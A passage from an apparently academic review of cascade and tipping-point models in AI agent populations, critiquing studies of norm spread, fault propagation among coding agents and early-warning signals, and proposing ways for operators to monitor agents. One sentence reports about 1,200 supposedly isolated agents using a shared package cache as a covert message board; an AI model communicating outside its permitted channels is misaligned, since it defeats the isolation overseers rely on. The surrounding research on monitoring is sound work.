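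The simulation therefore changes the structure and raises the threshold from one adopter to two at the same time. A jump would be expected in any threshold model, so it is little evidence about hubs. In pairs, the norm spread without a jump and from a smaller seed.

The published rules also do not fully explain the results. They give agents no way to drop the norm, yet populations that started with 5 percent adopters ended with fewer. If adoption were permanent, five adopters among 100 agents would soon convert everyone, because the simulation forms new groups in each of its 500 rounds. Agents must therefore have sometimes dropped the norm, and the reported critical seed of about 10 percent depends on how often they did.

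Lu and colleagues link the simulations to Moltbook with a formula that multiplies four measures of network structure. In the formula, more unequal degrees make contagion stronger, although they describe unequal degrees as suppressing it. They also calculate that Moltbook would need a critical mass of more than 30 percent of agents, and compare this with the 6.5 percent of its posts that get a reply. The comparison has no clear meaning because the two percentages measure different things.

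A further experiment used 22 language models. When agents met in pairs, the main score for group structure was the same for every model, because it depends only on how the researchers assigned agents to groups. Adoption of the norm varied by model from almost none to almost all of the agents, so the model had a large effect on contagion even with the structure held fixed.

In Baumann and Starnini's results, however, all four posts jumped on the network with hubs, each at a smaller seed than on the random network of similar density. Their network differs from Moltbook in many ways, but it is a counterexample to the idea that hubs generally prevent jumps.

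### Faults that need only one contact

Some cascades among agents need no reinforcement. In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) considers coding agents that work on the same repository. Two code changes are in contention if they are open at the same time and modify a common file. A fault in one change can then lead an agent to build a matching fault into the other, and this second fault remains after someone repairs the first.

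Russo assumes that a fault crosses each contention link with the same probability q. If a change reached along one link has κ further links on average, the fault spreads from it to an average of qκ more changes, so it can keep spreading when q exceeds 1/κ. This is the threshold of simple contagion and ordinary percolation, so the share of changes that a fault can reach grows continuously as q rises above 1/κ.

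Of 33,105 agent-written changes in 2,731 repositories, 42.5 percent were in thirteen repositories where this threshold is below 5 percent. Whether faults spread there depends on q, which nobody has measured. In a pilot study, Russo tried to replay twenty pairs of changes with a planted fault but obtained no valid measurement. A new fault cannot alter a recorded change, so a real test needs agents that are still working. The thresholds also don't account for the order of events, although a fault cannot spread to a change that has already closed.

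*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) uses the language of cascades even more loosely. Liu measures how three agents influence one another's preferred reasoning strategies and predicts a cascade when the largest eigenvalue of an influence matrix exceeds one. Every diagonal entry of the matrix is one, so any mutual influence, however weak, meets this condition. Liu acknowledges this and relies instead on how far the eigenvalue exceeds one. The experiment has no rule that requires several agents to change before another does, so it provides no evidence about threshold contagion.

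### Autocorrelation in a simulated society

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents work in shared factories, exchange messages, and can help or attack one another. Agents that run out of resources disappear, and some communities collapse. The researchers changed the values of half of the agents through their prompts, then measured how strongly the population's deviation from its average on one day correlated with its deviation on the next.

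| Residents' values | One-day correlation | Distance to the unstable population size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition removed | 0.958 | 21.4 |
| Unchanged | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Power removed | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Benevolence removed | 0.993 | 5.4 |

The last column is an estimate of how many residents a stable community can lose before it tends to collapse. Communities that could lose fewer residents had higher correlations, as the theory predicts. The probability of four conditions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 24, although both columns come from the same set of simulations.

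Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations only from communities that remained stable, so this comparison cannot test whether the signal rises before a collapse or how often it gives a false alarm. A fair test of early warning would follow collapsing and surviving communities under the same conditions, as Proverbio and colleagues did with beehives.

The correlations may also reflect something other than slow recovery. If a population recovers from shocks at a constant rate and has a one-day correlation of 0.958, its ten-day correlation should be about 0.65. In the communities without tradition, the correlation was negative at lags of eight to ten days. A population that is still growing towards its final size can also have highly correlated deviations without being close to a tipping point.

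In a real agent society, unrelated fluctuations could dominate the total activity on a busy platform, and the signal may then appear too late instead, as in the model of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen.

### Early warning for deployed agents

A better approach for deployed agents is to calculate the branching number from a map of their links and the probability that each agent that has not shared a post will do so when one more contact does. If the post has stopped spreading and such an agent has d contacts, m of whom have shared it, this probability is s(m + 1, d). The agent's operator can measure it by asking a copy of the agent, which leaves the real population undisturbed.

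An operator could also run such tests before switching to a new model. On the denser random network, the gun post reaches most of the agents from a 10 percent seed, while the post on stopping migration needs a seed about twice as large. If a new model changed the agents' response by as much as the response differs between these two posts, the next post could spread through most of the network even though all earlier posts had stayed small. The operator could detect this change by testing the new model, but not by looking at past cascades.

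The contact network is harder to determine than the agents' response. Russo recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used a shared package cache as a message board. A map of their permitted links would have shown no contacts. Even on an ordinary platform, links form and disappear, so the measurement must cover the resulting degrees.

The number of queries grows with the square of the largest degree. At 200 queries per combination, covering every degree up to 1,000 would take about 100 million queries for each post. Interpolation would take far fewer queries, but Baumann and Starnini leave open whether the responses are regular enough for it.

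Memory and differences between agents make thresholds harder to measure. A copy of an agent must include its memory, because two agents with the same number of sharing contacts may respond differently if their histories differ. A population with several models needs a separate measurement for each model and a record of which agents use which. Every update makes some of these measurements obsolete.

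Some of the necessary records already exist. The next table compares the Moltbook data that Lu and colleagues used with the records of agent-written code changes that Russo used.

| Needed record | Moltbook | Code changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When each agent acted | Yes, for posts and comments | Yes, for opening, merging and closing |
| Who could influence whom | Partly, from shared threads | Partly, from shared files |
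| What each agent saw before it acted | No | No |
| Which agents saw something and did not act | No | No |
| Which model acted | Only as reported in agents' profiles | The product, but not the running copy |

The most serious gap is the lack of records of what agents saw. Without these records, researchers cannot tell an agent that saw five contacts share a post but did not share it from one that never saw the post, so they cannot estimate thresholds from behaviour alone. Operators could close much of this gap more easily for agents than for people, because a language model's input passes through software that can log it.
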